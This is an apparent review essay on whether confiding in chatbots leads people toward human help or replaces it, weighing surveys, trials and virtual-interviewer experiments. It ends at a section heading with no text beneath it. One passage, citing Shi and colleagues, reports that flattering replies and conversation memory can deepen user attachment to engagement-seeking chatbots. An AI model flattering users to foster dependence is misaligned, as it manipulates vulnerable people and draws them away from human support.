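# Does confiding in a machine lead people toward human help or away from it?

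## The question, and what an answer would have to measure

Disclosure means telling another party something personal that one could have kept private. Confiding means disclosing something distressing or secret. People usually confide in other people, but since the 1960s, when programmers wrote the first chatbots that imitated a psychotherapist, they have sometimes confided in computers. Many now confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which their makers did not build for mental health care.

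Observers disagree about how confiding in a machine affects people's dealings with one another. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) noted in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* that some clinicians warn AI could eventually replace human counsellors. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* that chatbots could act as a bridge to other people. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) notes that there is little work on whether repeated use of AI support strengthens, redirects or displaces a person's human connections.

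Under the rehearsal hypothesis, confiding in a machine makes people more likely to confide in a person later, perhaps because the words come more easily the second time. Under the opposing substitution hypothesis, it makes them less likely to do so, perhaps because the need has passed; economists call this crowding out. A third possibility is that the machine supplements human help, so people use it without changing how much human help they use. "Human help" means support from any other person, whether informal (friends, family, peers) or formal (doctors, therapists, crisis lines).

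All three hypotheses can be true at once, for different people. In October 2025 Ueda and colleagues surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50, including 511 who used AI for mental health support and had at some time seen a mental health professional. Of these 511, 28.4% said they had seen professionals less often since they started using AI, 57.3% about as often and 14.3% more often. Among those in counselling at the time of the survey, 25.6% said more often and 15.7% less often, while among those who had been in counselling only in the past, 8.6% said more often and 34.8% less often. We cannot tell from these figures how many people fit each hypothesis, because they record perceived changes, and someone whose therapy had ended for unrelated reasons could truthfully answer "less". But they do show why an average can mislead, since an average effect of zero might mean either that chatbots change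 nothing or that they lead as many people toward clinicians as away from them.

Ajmani and colleagues found a similar spread in a much smaller group, 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Afterwards 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, and 16% went to sleep. Nobody called a helpline, although some of the chatbots kept recommending one. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and paid $50 per completed survey, so the participants were already within reach of help and willing to write about it. One participant phoned a regular therapist the next morning and described the chatbot as a life-saving bridge. The chatbot may have led to that call, but a person with a regular therapist might well have phoned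 anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how often that happens.

### From noticing a problem to speaking openly

Help-seeking is the process of recognising a problem and getting help with it. The standard account comes from the Australian psychologist Debra Rickwood and her collaborators, and ReachOut's *Breaking down barriers to help-seeking*, a guide for schools, presents it in four stages. First, a person notices symptoms and judges that they may need someone else's help. Second, the person has to be able to describe the problem in words others can understand, and feel comfortable doing so. Third, a source of help has to be available, and the person has to know how to reach it. Fourth, the person has to be willing to approach that source and disclose the problem. *Autonomy versus support* describes the process as non-linear, with a decision at every stage, so people can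 stall or turn back at any point.

Talking to a machine belongs mostly to the second stage of Rickwood's model, expression. In *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025) used categories based on that model to sort 4,073 messages about low mood that people had sent to SimSimi, a social chatbot, between 2016 and 2021. They found that 75.3% expressed depressed feelings and only 4.1% asked for ways of coping. SimSimi was then much worse at conversation than today's chatbots, which may draw out more requests for advice. Still, the pattern raises the question of whether users who put their distress into words for a chatbot go on to tell a person or stop there.

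To judge the evidence, we can divide the later stages more finely into five steps: recognise the problem, decide to tell someone, make contact, attend, and speak openly. The fifth is easy to overlook because most services count only the fourth. In a review of when and how young people seek professional help, Rickwood, Deane and Wilson (2007) reported that older adolescents who visit a general practitioner alone are often reluctant to mention emotional problems, for fear that the doctor will tell someone or think them weak or abnormal. A patient who stays silent for these reasons has attended but not spoken openly. Something similar may happen in therapy. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed Belgian psychology students who used chatbots for such support. Of the 42 who had a current or former therapist, 35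 had not told the therapist about the chatbot. They may still have told the therapist everything they told the chatbot; the survey did not establish whether they had.

The outcome has to be contact with people, whether or not talking to a machine also counts as seeking help. Rickwood, Thomas and Bradford (2012), in *Help-seeking measures in mental health*, noted that help could come from sources that involved no actual person, and they classed these as self-help. Ajmani and colleagues regard turning to a chatbot in a crisis as help-seeking in its own right. That reasonably describes what the person is doing, but if it were the outcome, everyone who opened a chatbot would have sought help, and substitution for human help would be impossible by definition.

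It also matters who gives the help. Friends and family are often the first to hear about a problem, and Rickwood and colleagues described them as a significant part of the route to professional services. *Breaking down barriers to mental healthcare access in prison*, an interview study from Norway, adds that people may confide in friends and family instead of a professional, and that friends and family can discourage formal help as well as encourage it. A machine could therefore increase one kind of help while reducing the other. Imagine a chatbot that persuades a man to book a doctor's appointment but also replaces his evening calls to his sister. A study would record a gain if it counted appointments and a loss if it counted calls. Losing the calls could also make him less likely to get to the appointment, if his sister would have driven him there. Most of the help-seeking studies that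 Rickwood and colleagues reviewed were poorly suited to detecting these effects, since 66% dealt with formal help alone and 2% with informal help alone. The other 32% covered both.

### How close each measure comes to the last step

Researchers seldom observe one person speaking openly to another. They usually record something that happens earlier or is easier to measure. The table lists the five kinds of outcome that recur in the literature, weakest first.

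| Outcome | What the researcher has | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | An answer to "would you seek help if…?" | The person never acts on it |
| Stated preference | A choice between confidants, such as a chatbot and a counsellor | People use confidants they do not prefer, and neglect ones they do |
| Reported contact | The person's own account of having told or visited someone | Poor memory, flattering answers, a vague time period |
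| Recorded referral | A service's log that it sent the person on to another | The person does not turn up |
| Attendance | A clinic's record of the visit | The person turns up and says little |

This ranking of evidence suits formal help better than informal help. Conversations with friends have no appointment records, so people's own reports of them are usually the best evidence available.

Few of the 316 articles that Rickwood and colleagues collected used strong measures. Of these studies, 48% measured past behaviour, 44% attitudes and 12% intentions (some measured more than one), but only 2% used behavioural records from a database. About 70% did not state a time period, which makes it hard to link any help people said they had sought to what came before it.

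Willingness ranks lowest because people so often fail to act on it. Doll, Michel and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors of help-seeking behaviour in people with mental health problems*, followed 307 residents of the Swiss canton of Bern with mental health problems for three years. At the start, 84.7% said they would definitely or probably seek professional help for a serious emotional problem, but only 22.5% sought any help over the three years. Those who sought help were only slightly more likely to have said they would (88.4%) than those who did not (83.6%). Poor everyday functioning and having sought help before did predict help-seeking.

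The gap is somewhat less damning than it looks, because the question was about a *serious* problem, while a single positive answer in a screening interview was enough to place someone among the 307. Many of those who did not seek help may have judged, correctly, that their problem was minor. *Ready, Willing and Able?* also followed people with untreated depressive symptoms and found that intentions did predict who went on to seek help, in models that explained 22–23% of the variation. But *Intersectionality in help-seeking for eating disorders* cites a survey of people with probable eating disorders in which 55.8% intended to seek treatment and 12% had ever received it. A rise in willingness after talking to a chatbot is therefore weak evidence for rehearsal and not a reliable forecast of visits.

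### What the same people would have done otherwise

Even a perfect record of attendance would leave a harder problem. Testing either hypothesis requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without the machine, and nobody can directly observe this counterfactual.

An example, in which every number is invented, shows how wrong an answer can be without it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people who confide in a chatbot are severely distressed, compared with 200 of 1,000 who do not. Without the chatbot, 50% of severely distressed people and 10% of everyone else would see a clinician within the year. Suppose the chatbot lowers those rates to 40% and 5%.

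| Invented figures: people who see a clinician | Users, as things are | The same users, had there been no chatbot | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe distress | 240 of 600 | 300 of 600 | 100 of 200 |
| Milder or none | 20 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 80 of 800 |
| All | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

In this invented world, the chatbot has kept 80 of its users from seeing a clinician, which lowers the share of users who see one by eight percentage points. A survey would show a gap of the same size in the opposite direction, with 26% of users seeing a clinician against 18% of non-users, and a hasty reader would conclude that chatbots lead people to care.

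The example has a selection problem, because the people who choose the machine already differ from those who do not. Such differences also appear in real studies. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, turned to it for help with their mental health. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and income.

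A researcher can try to correct the comparison by matching users with non-users who are equally distressed. In the table, 40% of severely distressed users see clinicians, compared with 50% of severely distressed non-users, which reveals the harm. This works because the two groups differ only in distress. Real users may also differ in money, free time, past experience of therapy and shame, and a researcher can adjust only for what was measured. Selection can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Doll and colleagues found that people who expected to feel embarrassed about professional help were less likely to seek it. If the same people are drawn to chatbots, users will see clinicians at a lower rate than non-users, and a harmless chatbot will look like a substitute.

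Causation may also run in reverse, with contact with clinicians, or the loss of it, leading people to the chatbot. Someone may use ChatGPT while on a waiting list, between therapy sessions, or instead of looking for a new therapist when theirs retires. Ueda and colleagues found that people currently in counselling had about twice the odds of using AI for support as people who had never had counselling, and more than half of the Belgian students whom Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed were in treatment or had been. Rehearsal would produce that pattern, but so would a habit of talking about one's troubles, acquired in therapy and then extended to a machine. Following the same people over time helps establish which came first, but it does not remove the problem, because people tend to start confiding in anything when they are getting worse, which is also when they would have called a doctor.

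Random assignment deals with all of these problems. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, distress, money, shame and waiting lists will differ between the groups only by chance, and the group without the chatbot can fill the missing column of the table. Such trials can also measure what people actually do. In *Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors*, Bora, Biswal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of programmes meant to encourage help-seeking. Of the 29 programmes that aimed to change behaviour, 16 did. One of these, a screening programme tested among 12,909 high-school students, quadrupled the rate at which students started with a service.

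Random assignment still leaves problems, mostly to do with time and who takes part. People are slow to seek help. If the 22.5% in Bern had sought help at an even pace over the three years, about six people in every thousand would have done so in any one month, so a month-long trial with a few hundred participants would record almost no cases. This pushes experimenters back toward measuring willingness to seek help. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, for instance, is a randomised experiment that uses written scenarios and includes intentions to seek professional help among its outcomes. The design is strong, but intention is the weakest measure in the ranking. Paid volunteers may also keep talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have dropped after a day, or may not be troubled enough to need anyone's help. And a trial assigns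 people a confidant, whereas outside the laboratory they choose one or drift into confiding. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI often begins by accident, during an ordinary task. A chatbot's effect on people told to confide in it may differ from its effect on someone who opened it to fix a cover letter and ended up writing about a divorce.

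## Why confiding in a machine might prompt human disclosure or replace it

A woman who has never told anyone about her panic attacks may lack the words, think the attacks too trivial to mention, or dread the reaction. Talking to a machine might remove any of these obstacles and so serve as rehearsal for telling a person. It might also substitute for telling a person by relieving her distress, taking up time she would have spent with friends, becoming her usual confidant, or keeping her from finding out that her friends would not have minded. These mechanisms rest on different assumptions, and each could fail for a different reason.

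### How practice might carry over to people

The simplest way confiding in a machine might prompt human disclosure is by helping people find words. This assumes that people stay silent partly because they cannot describe what is wrong, that explaining it to a machine gives them a description, and that they can reuse that description with a person. Valkenburg and Peter (2011), in *Online Communication Among Adolescents*, treated self-disclosure as a skill that young people have to learn and practise. According to their review, a screen is a comfortable place to practise because the writer can edit a message before sending it and nobody sees the writer blush. About one in three adolescents preferred online communication to face-to-face talk for intimate topics such as love, sex and things they were ashamed of.

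The last premise is doubtful, because a man who has spent twenty minutes arranging three sentences for ChatGPT still has to say them aloud to a doctor who may interrupt. If chatbots lead people to human help by helping them find words, people who have confided in one should describe their problem sooner and more fully at their next appointment than similar people who have not. If both groups gave equally sparse accounts, that would count against this mechanism even if the chatbot users had booked more appointments, because something other than better wording must have led them to book.

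Confiding in a chatbot might also show people that a problem is serious. *Relationship between mental health literacy and professional psychological help-seeking attitudes in China* draws on a model of health disclosure in which people must have some sensitivity to their own mental health problems before they can decide to tell anyone. A chatbot could provide that sensitivity. For example, someone who complains of tiredness might read in reply that weeks of poor sleep and lost interest can be signs of depression. They would then have to believe it and conclude that they need help from a person. A chatbot can also lead someone to decide that a problem is minor, and if that is correct, not seeing a clinician does no harm. If users came to rate their problems as more serious but saw clinicians no more often, something other than ignorance was holding them back.

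The idea that people learn from a machine that disclosure is survivable depends on a bolder assumption, that someone who expects ridicule will expect less of it from people after a chatbot responds calmly. That calm reply is poor evidence of how a friend would react, because a chatbot cannot end a friendship or gossip at the office. An easy first step can still help. Therapists who treat a fear of dogs may begin with pictures of dogs, but the treatment eventually has to include a real dog.

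In *A burden in your heart* (2016), a study of girls who had survived sexual abuse, the girls chose a time, a place and a person to tell, then faced that person's reaction, which could be supportive or hostile. The consequences continued to shape whom they told and how. If people generally learn about disclosure through such encounters, a warm reply from a chatbot may teach them only that chatbots are safe to confide in. Researchers could test this by asking users, before and after a few weeks of confiding in a chatbot, how they expect a particular friend to react. If users grew more comfortable with the chatbot but expected the same reaction from the friend, that would be evidence against the idea that confiding in a machine prompts human disclosure by changing the reactions people expect.

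### Adolescents who opened up online first

Psychologists asked a similar question about the internet long before chatbots could converse well. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues, in *Gender differences in online and offline self-disclosure in pre-adolescence and adolescence* (2011), surveyed 690 young people aged 10 to 17 three times, six months apart, about what they disclosed online and offline. They compared three hypotheses. The rehearsal hypothesis predicts that more disclosure online will precede more disclosure face to face. The displacement hypothesis holds that online disclosure replaces offline disclosure. The "rich-get-richer" hypothesis holds that those who already open up easily offline benefit most from doing so online. Repeated surveys help to separate these hypotheses because they show which changes came first.

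They found the most support for rehearsal. Both boys and girls seemed to practise online for offline conversations, and the pattern was clearest among boys in early adolescence, who typically find it hard to open up in person. Girls' disclosure, both online and offline, rose sharply between the ages of 10 and 13 and then levelled off, while boys' followed the same course about two years later. *Revealing the self in a digital world* (Towner, Grint and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 19 studies, reports that boys preferred disclosing online at 12 and 13, but that this preference disappeared after 13, when their offline disclosure climbed steeply.

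This is the most direct precedent for rehearsal, but it does not show that practice caused the change. Boys who were going to become more talkative anyway might have started where talking was easiest and then moved on to face-to-face conversation, even if the practice did not help them.

The result is even harder to apply to chatbots, because the adolescents were disclosing to people. A boy who messaged a friend about his parents' divorce had already told someone, and the friend could bring it up at school the next day. Another study that Towner and colleagues reviewed found that adolescents who used instant messaging more were better at starting friendships offline. This was apparently because they talked with a wider variety of people online, which a chatbot doesn't let them do.

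Towner and colleagues also concluded that online disclosure was generally less fulfilling than disclosure face to face. That may be part of why the boys moved on from practising online to confiding in person. Confiding in a chatbot may not feel less fulfilling than confiding in a person. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Yaoxi Shi and colleagues cite research in which people often rated AI's emotional replies as more supportive than human ones. If dissatisfaction leads people to confide in friends instead, a chatbot that responds poorly might prompt more of them to do so than one that responds well.

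### Relief, and how long it lasts

The best-known argument for substitution builds on the "fever model" of disclosure, a theory about talking to people that the psychologist William Stiles proposed in 1987. Carbone and Loewenstein explain in *The drive to disclose* that disclosure is related to psychological distress as fever is to infection. Both are signs of an underlying problem and part of the recovery from it, and both increase with its severity. Distress therefore drives people to disclose, and disclosing helps relieve it. The argument for substitution also assumes that a machine can provide this relief, and that someone who feels relieved has little reason left to tell anyone else.

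There is reasonable evidence that relief does not depend on a listener's response. Carbone and Loewenstein compare the desire to disclose to hunger, which eating satisfies. They surveyed 195 people who had made anonymous confessions online, 87% of whom had done so at least partly to vent. These people reported feeling better afterwards, and getting a reply made almost no difference. If an unanswered post can bring relief, a chatbot's attentive reply presumably can too. This evidence does not show whether people who feel better then tell fewer friends.

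Distress often drives people to talk. In six studies from 1991, which Carbone and Loewenstein describe, Bernard Rimé and colleagues asked people to recall emotional events and say whether they had told anyone about them. They had done so about 90% of the time, and more than half of the time on the same day. The more disruptive the event, the more likely they were to have talked about it. Later experiments with film clips suggested that emotion has to reach a certain intensity before it prompts more talk. Participants who watched an intensely emotional clip talked about it more with a friend than other participants did, but a moderately emotional clip prompted no more talk than a neutral one.

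The link is weaker for the things people find hardest to say. Carbone and Loewenstein asked 551 people to rate how much they wanted to share various experiences, from −5 (an overwhelming desire to withhold) to 5 (an overwhelming desire to share). An infuriating encounter with customer service averaged 3.63, and a painful childhood memory averaged −0.79. *From defense to reconstruction* notes that people under stress often avoid company and suppress negative information about themselves. In *Disclosure of anxiety in everyday life*, 81 people with high social anxiety were less likely than 79 with low social anxiety to disclose their anxiety during conversations that made them anxious.

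A defender of the fever model could reply that these people do feel the urge to talk but fear stops them, and that a machine that seemed safe would let them act on that urge. But if someone would never have told another person, a chatbot has no human disclosure to replace, so confiding in it can only lead them to tell a person or make no difference. It could still replace disclosure by people who are silent now but would have told someone as their distress grew. Relief should therefore cause substitution mainly among people who already talk readily about their troubles.

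Even for them, Rimé's work on what he called the "social sharing of emotion" suggests that one conversation may not be enough. He found that people typically talk about the same emotional event several times, with several people. Rimé and Zech (2001), in *The Social Sharing of Emotion*, add that people want to be with those closest to them and want them to know what happened. A woman who tells a chatbot about her miscarriage may feel calmer, but she still has to tell her sister if she wants her to know.

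Confiding may also help less than people feel it does. Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, ran two experiments in which some participants talked about a negative emotional experience. Comparison groups described the event factually, talked about something trivial or another emotional event, or did not talk. Talking about the feelings did not speed emotional recovery, although participants who did so reported more benefit from the session than the others. If an event still hurts, a person may want to talk again a few days later, so the chatbot may only delay a call to a friend. But the chatbot will still be available then, and the person could keep returning to it instead of talking to several people.

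To help settle this, researchers could recruit people who had just had a bad day, give half of them a chatbot to confide in, and record whom everyone told each day over the following week. If the chatbot group told fewer people on the first day but had caught up by the seventh, relief would only have delayed disclosure. If the two groups told equal numbers of people throughout, the relief argument would be wrong, even if the chatbot users felt much better.

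People who confide in a chatbot instead of a friend can also miss out on help from others the friend would have told. *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* describes how listeners feel emotion in turn and then tell others what they have heard. A woman who tells one friend about a redundancy may get a call two days later from another friend offering work or a meal, help she did not ask for and might have been too proud to request. A chatbot does not usually pass the news on, which is much of its appeal to someone with a secret but a drawback for someone who needs help.

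### Lost time and new habits

The displacement hypothesis, which dates from early research on internet use, is that time online replaces time with other people. Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, describe a version in which online communication takes time away from existing friends and so makes those friendships worse. The competing stimulation hypothesis is that online communication leads to more time with existing friends and better friendships. *Online–Offline Social Interaction, Interpersonal Well-Being, and Age Cohort Resilience Among Chinese Adolescents* notes that both hypotheses have been supported, in different circumstances.

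*Social media use and social connectedness among adolescents in the United Kingdom* divides displacement into lost time and the replacement of close relationships with weak ones. Lost time seems a poor explanation for most confiding in chatbots, since ten minutes of typing at two in the morning, when friends are asleep, takes little time away from them. The paper also cites a study that repeatedly questioned people during daily life and found little evidence that technology displaced time with parents. A chatbot could more plausibly displace particular conversations. Two friends might meet as often as before but talk about football because one of them had already discussed his marriage with ChatGPT. To rule this out, researchers would have to find that users had as many personal conversations as before, not just as many meetings.

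Shi and colleagues argue that such a change could become permanent because the choice of confidant is path dependent, meaning that choosing a confidant once makes the same choice likelier next time. In their account, someone who has drifted into confiding in a chatbot gets a better reply than they expected, so they think more highly of AI for support and turn to it sooner the next time they are upset. Human support begins to look worse by comparison, because friends are sometimes busy, distracted or asleep. They add that companies benefit when users return and so have reasons to strengthen the habit, and that flattering replies and memory of past conversations can deepen attachment.

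The analogy Shi and colleagues use shows that this is an ordinary process. A person who gets a warm response from a colleague is more likely to confide in that colleague again and less likely to confide in others. People wouldn't normally call that a crisis. Shi and colleagues think the effect is stronger with AI because AI is so reliable, which is plausible but needs separate evidence. In the experiment they cite, participants' preferences moved toward AI over 28 days, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour.

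Path dependence could also lead users back to people. If a chatbot persuades someone to call a brother and the brother responds kindly, the same process should make a second call likelier. The paper's proposal that chatbots periodically encourage users to share their concerns with a friend, a relative or a professional relies on something like this. Whether users move toward people or toward chatbots depends on whose response turns out better than they expected. The argument for substitution would weaken if regular users still went to people on bad days as often as they did before using the chatbot, even if they now said they preferred AI.

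### Fears that nobody corrects

Confiding in a machine could keep people from learning how willing others are to help, even if they never come to prefer the machine. Research by Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley, and by Michael Kardas and colleagues, suggests that people overestimate how much they burden others. Someone who thinks a friend "has enough on her plate" discovers the mistake by confiding in her and seeing that she is glad to help. If they always tell a machine instead, they keep the mistaken belief, and the next time something goes wrong, the machine seems like the considerate choice because it cannot feel burdened.

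This would cause much harm only if the missed conversations would have corrected people's overestimates of the burden on friends, which is not obvious. Adults who overestimate it have usually had decades of conversations with friends that did not correct them. Perhaps they treat each kind response as an exception, or suspect that the friend was only being polite. If so, missing a few more conversations may not matter much. The argument is stronger for adolescents, who have had less experience, and for people who have never told anyone about a particular problem. It would be much weaker if long-term chatbot users proved no more pessimistic about their friends' reactions than similar people who did not confide in chatbots.

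Some fears about confiding in people are justified. Carbone and Loewenstein list criticism, rejection and harmful responses from listeners among the known drawbacks of disclosure, and some of the girls in *A burden in your heart* faced hostility when they disclosed abuse. Disclosing distress at work can help people get care and adjustments to their jobs, but it can also expose them to stigma and discrimination, according to *A systematic review of the evidence relating to disclosure of psychological distress*. British and American law protects employees with mental health problems, but those who do not think of their distress as a "mental impairment" may not be covered.

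We can therefore infer little about any one person from the average error in people's fears. A teenager with a contemptuous father may predict his reaction accurately, and telling him would only hurt. People with bad listeners around them also have more reason to choose a chatbot, so users' fears may be more accurate than other people's. Some users would do better to tell someone else, such as a teacher or a doctor, and a study that counted only talks with parents would miss those conversations.

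### What each mechanism predicts

Most of the substitution mechanisms concern friends and family more than clinicians. People choose between a chatbot and a therapist partly on practical grounds. In *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, Park, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,155 American students and 651 other American adults about both. Participants expected more emotional support and more personal treatment from therapists, but considered AI more affordable and accessible. They did not rate stigma as a bigger concern with therapists than with AI, which counts against the idea that people choose machines mainly to avoid shame. Park and colleagues concluded that obstacles to one source of help push people toward the other. However, the survey measured intentions, and someone who turns to a chatbot because therapy costs too much is not giving up therapy they would otherwise have had.

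The predictions below follow from the premises of each mechanism, and the timings are rough inferences.

| Mechanism | Who is most affected | After how long | Which kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding words (rehearsal) | People who cannot yet describe the problem | By the next conversation or appointment | Informal and formal |
| Recognising that it is serious (rehearsal) | People who had thought it trivial | Days to decide, longer to be seen | Mainly formal |
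| Learning that disclosure is survivable (rehearsal) | People with exaggerated fears of judgement | Weeks of repeated disclosure | Mainly informal |
| Relief (substitution) | People who usually talk readily | Hours or days, perhaps only as a delay | Mainly informal |
| Displacement (substitution) | Heavy users with friends they would otherwise talk to | Weeks or months | Informal |
| Path dependence (substitution) | People whose early experiences with AI were better than expected | Weeks or months | Informal first, perhaps formal later |
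| Lost corrections (substitution) | People whose friends are kinder than they expect | Months or years | Mainly informal |

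## Laboratory interviews with virtual interviewers

In the 2010s, before chatbots could converse freely, psychologists tested whether people are less afraid of being judged when they talk to a machine. They used virtual interviewers, animated on-screen characters that ask questions aloud and react to the answers, and compared what people told these characters with what they told a person or wrote on a form. The systems used a fixed set of lines and now look primitive, but experimenters could control what participants believed about the listener, which isn't possible in a survey of chatbot users.

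### Believing that nobody is listening

For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health-screening interview. They all talked to the same animated character, with nobody else in the room. The character began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with cheerful topics such as what the person was proudest of. It nodded, smiled and offered brief sympathy.

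The researchers randomly told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interview. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing the virtual interviewer's lines. They independently varied whether software or a hidden operator was actually in control. Some participants in each group were therefore wrong about whether a human was listening, which let the researchers separate the effect of having a human listener from the effect of believing there was one.

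People who believed that software controlled the interviewer reported less fear of its judgement than people who believed a human operator was in control (an average questionnaire score of 16.54 against 18.61). They also scored lower on impression management, the habit of presenting oneself in a flattering light (56.29 against 59.76). Who was actually in control made no detectable difference to either score, although people found the system easier to use when a human ran it. The effects of belief were modest. The difference in impression management was 0.37 standard deviations. The paper reports 0.75 for fear, but its means and test statistic imply about 0.4.

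These scores measure how reluctant people felt, not how much they said. A second report on the research, led by Gale Lucas, also covered behaviour. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* described its finding that people disclosed more openly when they thought they were speaking only to a computer. They also showed sadness more freely, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Virtual Reality, Real Change* (2016). The 2014 experiment included no therapists, although that page, from the laboratory's own institute, repeats a news story's statement that people were more willing to disclose problems to virtual humans than to real therapists. The experiment compared a machine with an unseen stranger watching over a video link, who is an uninviting listener. One participant complained of not knowing the people who were listening in. People might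 have been much more open with a friend or a family doctor.

Before the analysis, the researchers also dropped 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, and then everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards whether a computer or a human had been in control. That left 154 people. Dropping participants after random assignment can undo some of its benefit, because people who accept what an experimenter tells them about a machine may differ from people who doubt it.

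If the result holds, it is a problem for the rehearsal hypothesis, because people lose the belief that made them less guarded as soon as they try to tell a human. The effect may not last, either. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in which people described themselves increasingly flatteringly to an animated character, while people using a text-based system gave less flattering accounts.

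### What soldiers left off the official form

Being judged can have practical consequences as well as social ones. American service members returning from a deployment must complete the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which asks about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Their answers go into their military health records, and many fear losing a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study in which soldiers who answered the same checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms and expressed more interest in receiving care.

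Lucas and colleagues tested whether people would disclose more to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous form. Their first study involved 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan, of whom they could analyse 24. Each answered three questions, about unwanted memories, avoidance and jumpiness, on the official form, on an anonymised copy and aloud to a virtual interviewer. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms out of three on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymised copy and 0.79 to the interviewer. The difference between the two forms could be due to chance, but the differences between the interviewer and each form were statistically significant.

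People disclosed more to the virtual interviewer than on the anonymised copy of the form. Lucas and colleagues attributed this to rapport, because neither carried a career risk. The different wording of the questions could also explain it. The form asked about the after-effects of a frightening or horrible experience in the past month, whereas the interviewer asked people to describe any recent times they had felt jumpy or easily startled, which almost anyone could do. Everyone also completed the anonymised copy before the interview, so they had already had a chance to think about their answers.

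The second study, with 132 current and former service members, used the interviewer's wording on the form too. The gap shrank, with 1.21 symptoms reported to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). It came entirely from the half of the sample with milder symptoms on a separate PTSD questionnaire, who reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. The other half reported almost the same number both ways. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer identified people whom ordinary screening misses. They may be right, but someone who would tick "no" on a form might mention a mild episode when asked aloud, and a researcher might count it as a "yes". The study had no clinical diagnosis for comparison, so the higher count could reflect either more honesty or looser counting.

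Soldiers who described nightmares to the interviewer were also not telling anyone who could treat them. In the first study, the researchers promised that the recordings would not leave the team. If the military put the interviewer's findings into health records, treatment could follow, but soldiers would again risk their careers by disclosing symptoms and would probably be less candid. This problem is more direct with questionnaires on clinic computers, because a clinician sees the answers.

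### Where the machine had no advantage

Another experiment tested whether believing that one's partner is a chatbot changes the effects of confiding. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner randomly assigned people to talk about either a personal concern or their schedule for the day, according to Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Every participant chatted with a human, but the researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot. *Replika in the Metaverse* gives the sample as 98 people and reports that those who thought they had confided in a chatbot gained as much, emotionally and in other ways, as those who knew they had confided in a person. Participants benefited more from talking about feelings than from reciting facts.

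A person wrote this "chatbot's" replies, so it was much better than any real chatbot in 2018. Today's language models come closer, so this result may apply better now. The finding doesn't contradict the 2014 result, because feeling less afraid while talking is different from feeling better afterwards. Benefits that are equal at the end of a conversation may also differ later. In a Stanford dissertation, Ho (2018) reported that people's disclosure behaviour and future well-being varied with the partner's identity.

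Studies comparing machines with actual human interviewers give less consistent results. Lucas and colleagues cite work by Pickard and colleagues (2016) in which people felt more comfortable disclosing to an automated interviewer than to its human counterpart. But people may still say more to someone who makes them slightly uncomfortable and asks good questions. In *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018) had 55 Japanese students interviewed twice, in random order, once by an animated female character and once by a male clinical psychologist with more than ten years' experience. The students felt far more rapport with the psychologist. They also told him more about past depression and about anxiety, especially social anxiety, and went into more detail.

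The machine did better on eating disorders. One woman told it that her periods had stopped but did not tell the psychologist. Another reported binge eating more than twice a week to the machine but only once in six months to him. There were only four such cases, and the psychologist's sex may have mattered more than his being human. Yokotani and colleagues suggest that the students found it easier to discuss menstruation and body shape with a female character. The psychologist's advantage on depression and anxiety is also uncertain, because he used a longer interview that covered past as well as current problems. Still, the pattern makes sense, because skilled questions help people explain a complicated history, while a single embarrassing fact is easier to disclose when no human is present.

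Machines can lose their advantage in getting candid answers when people have little to hide. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults chatted with two identical scripted programs, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found the exchange more comforting, even though most of them suspected that both were chatbots. The questions were about health, work, social life and goals, which people can discuss without much shame. Longer answers are also not necessarily more revealing, and the answers to D12 expressed stronger emotion. With so few participants, the experiment is weak evidence that people tell humans more, but it is a reason not to assume that they always tell machines more.

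Making a machine seem more human does not reliably help either. *Counseling Chatbot Design* reports that a visual cue in a counselling chatbot's interface reduced users' disclosure. This may be because a face on the screen brings back some of the feeling of being watched.

### A chatbot that asks to pass the answers on

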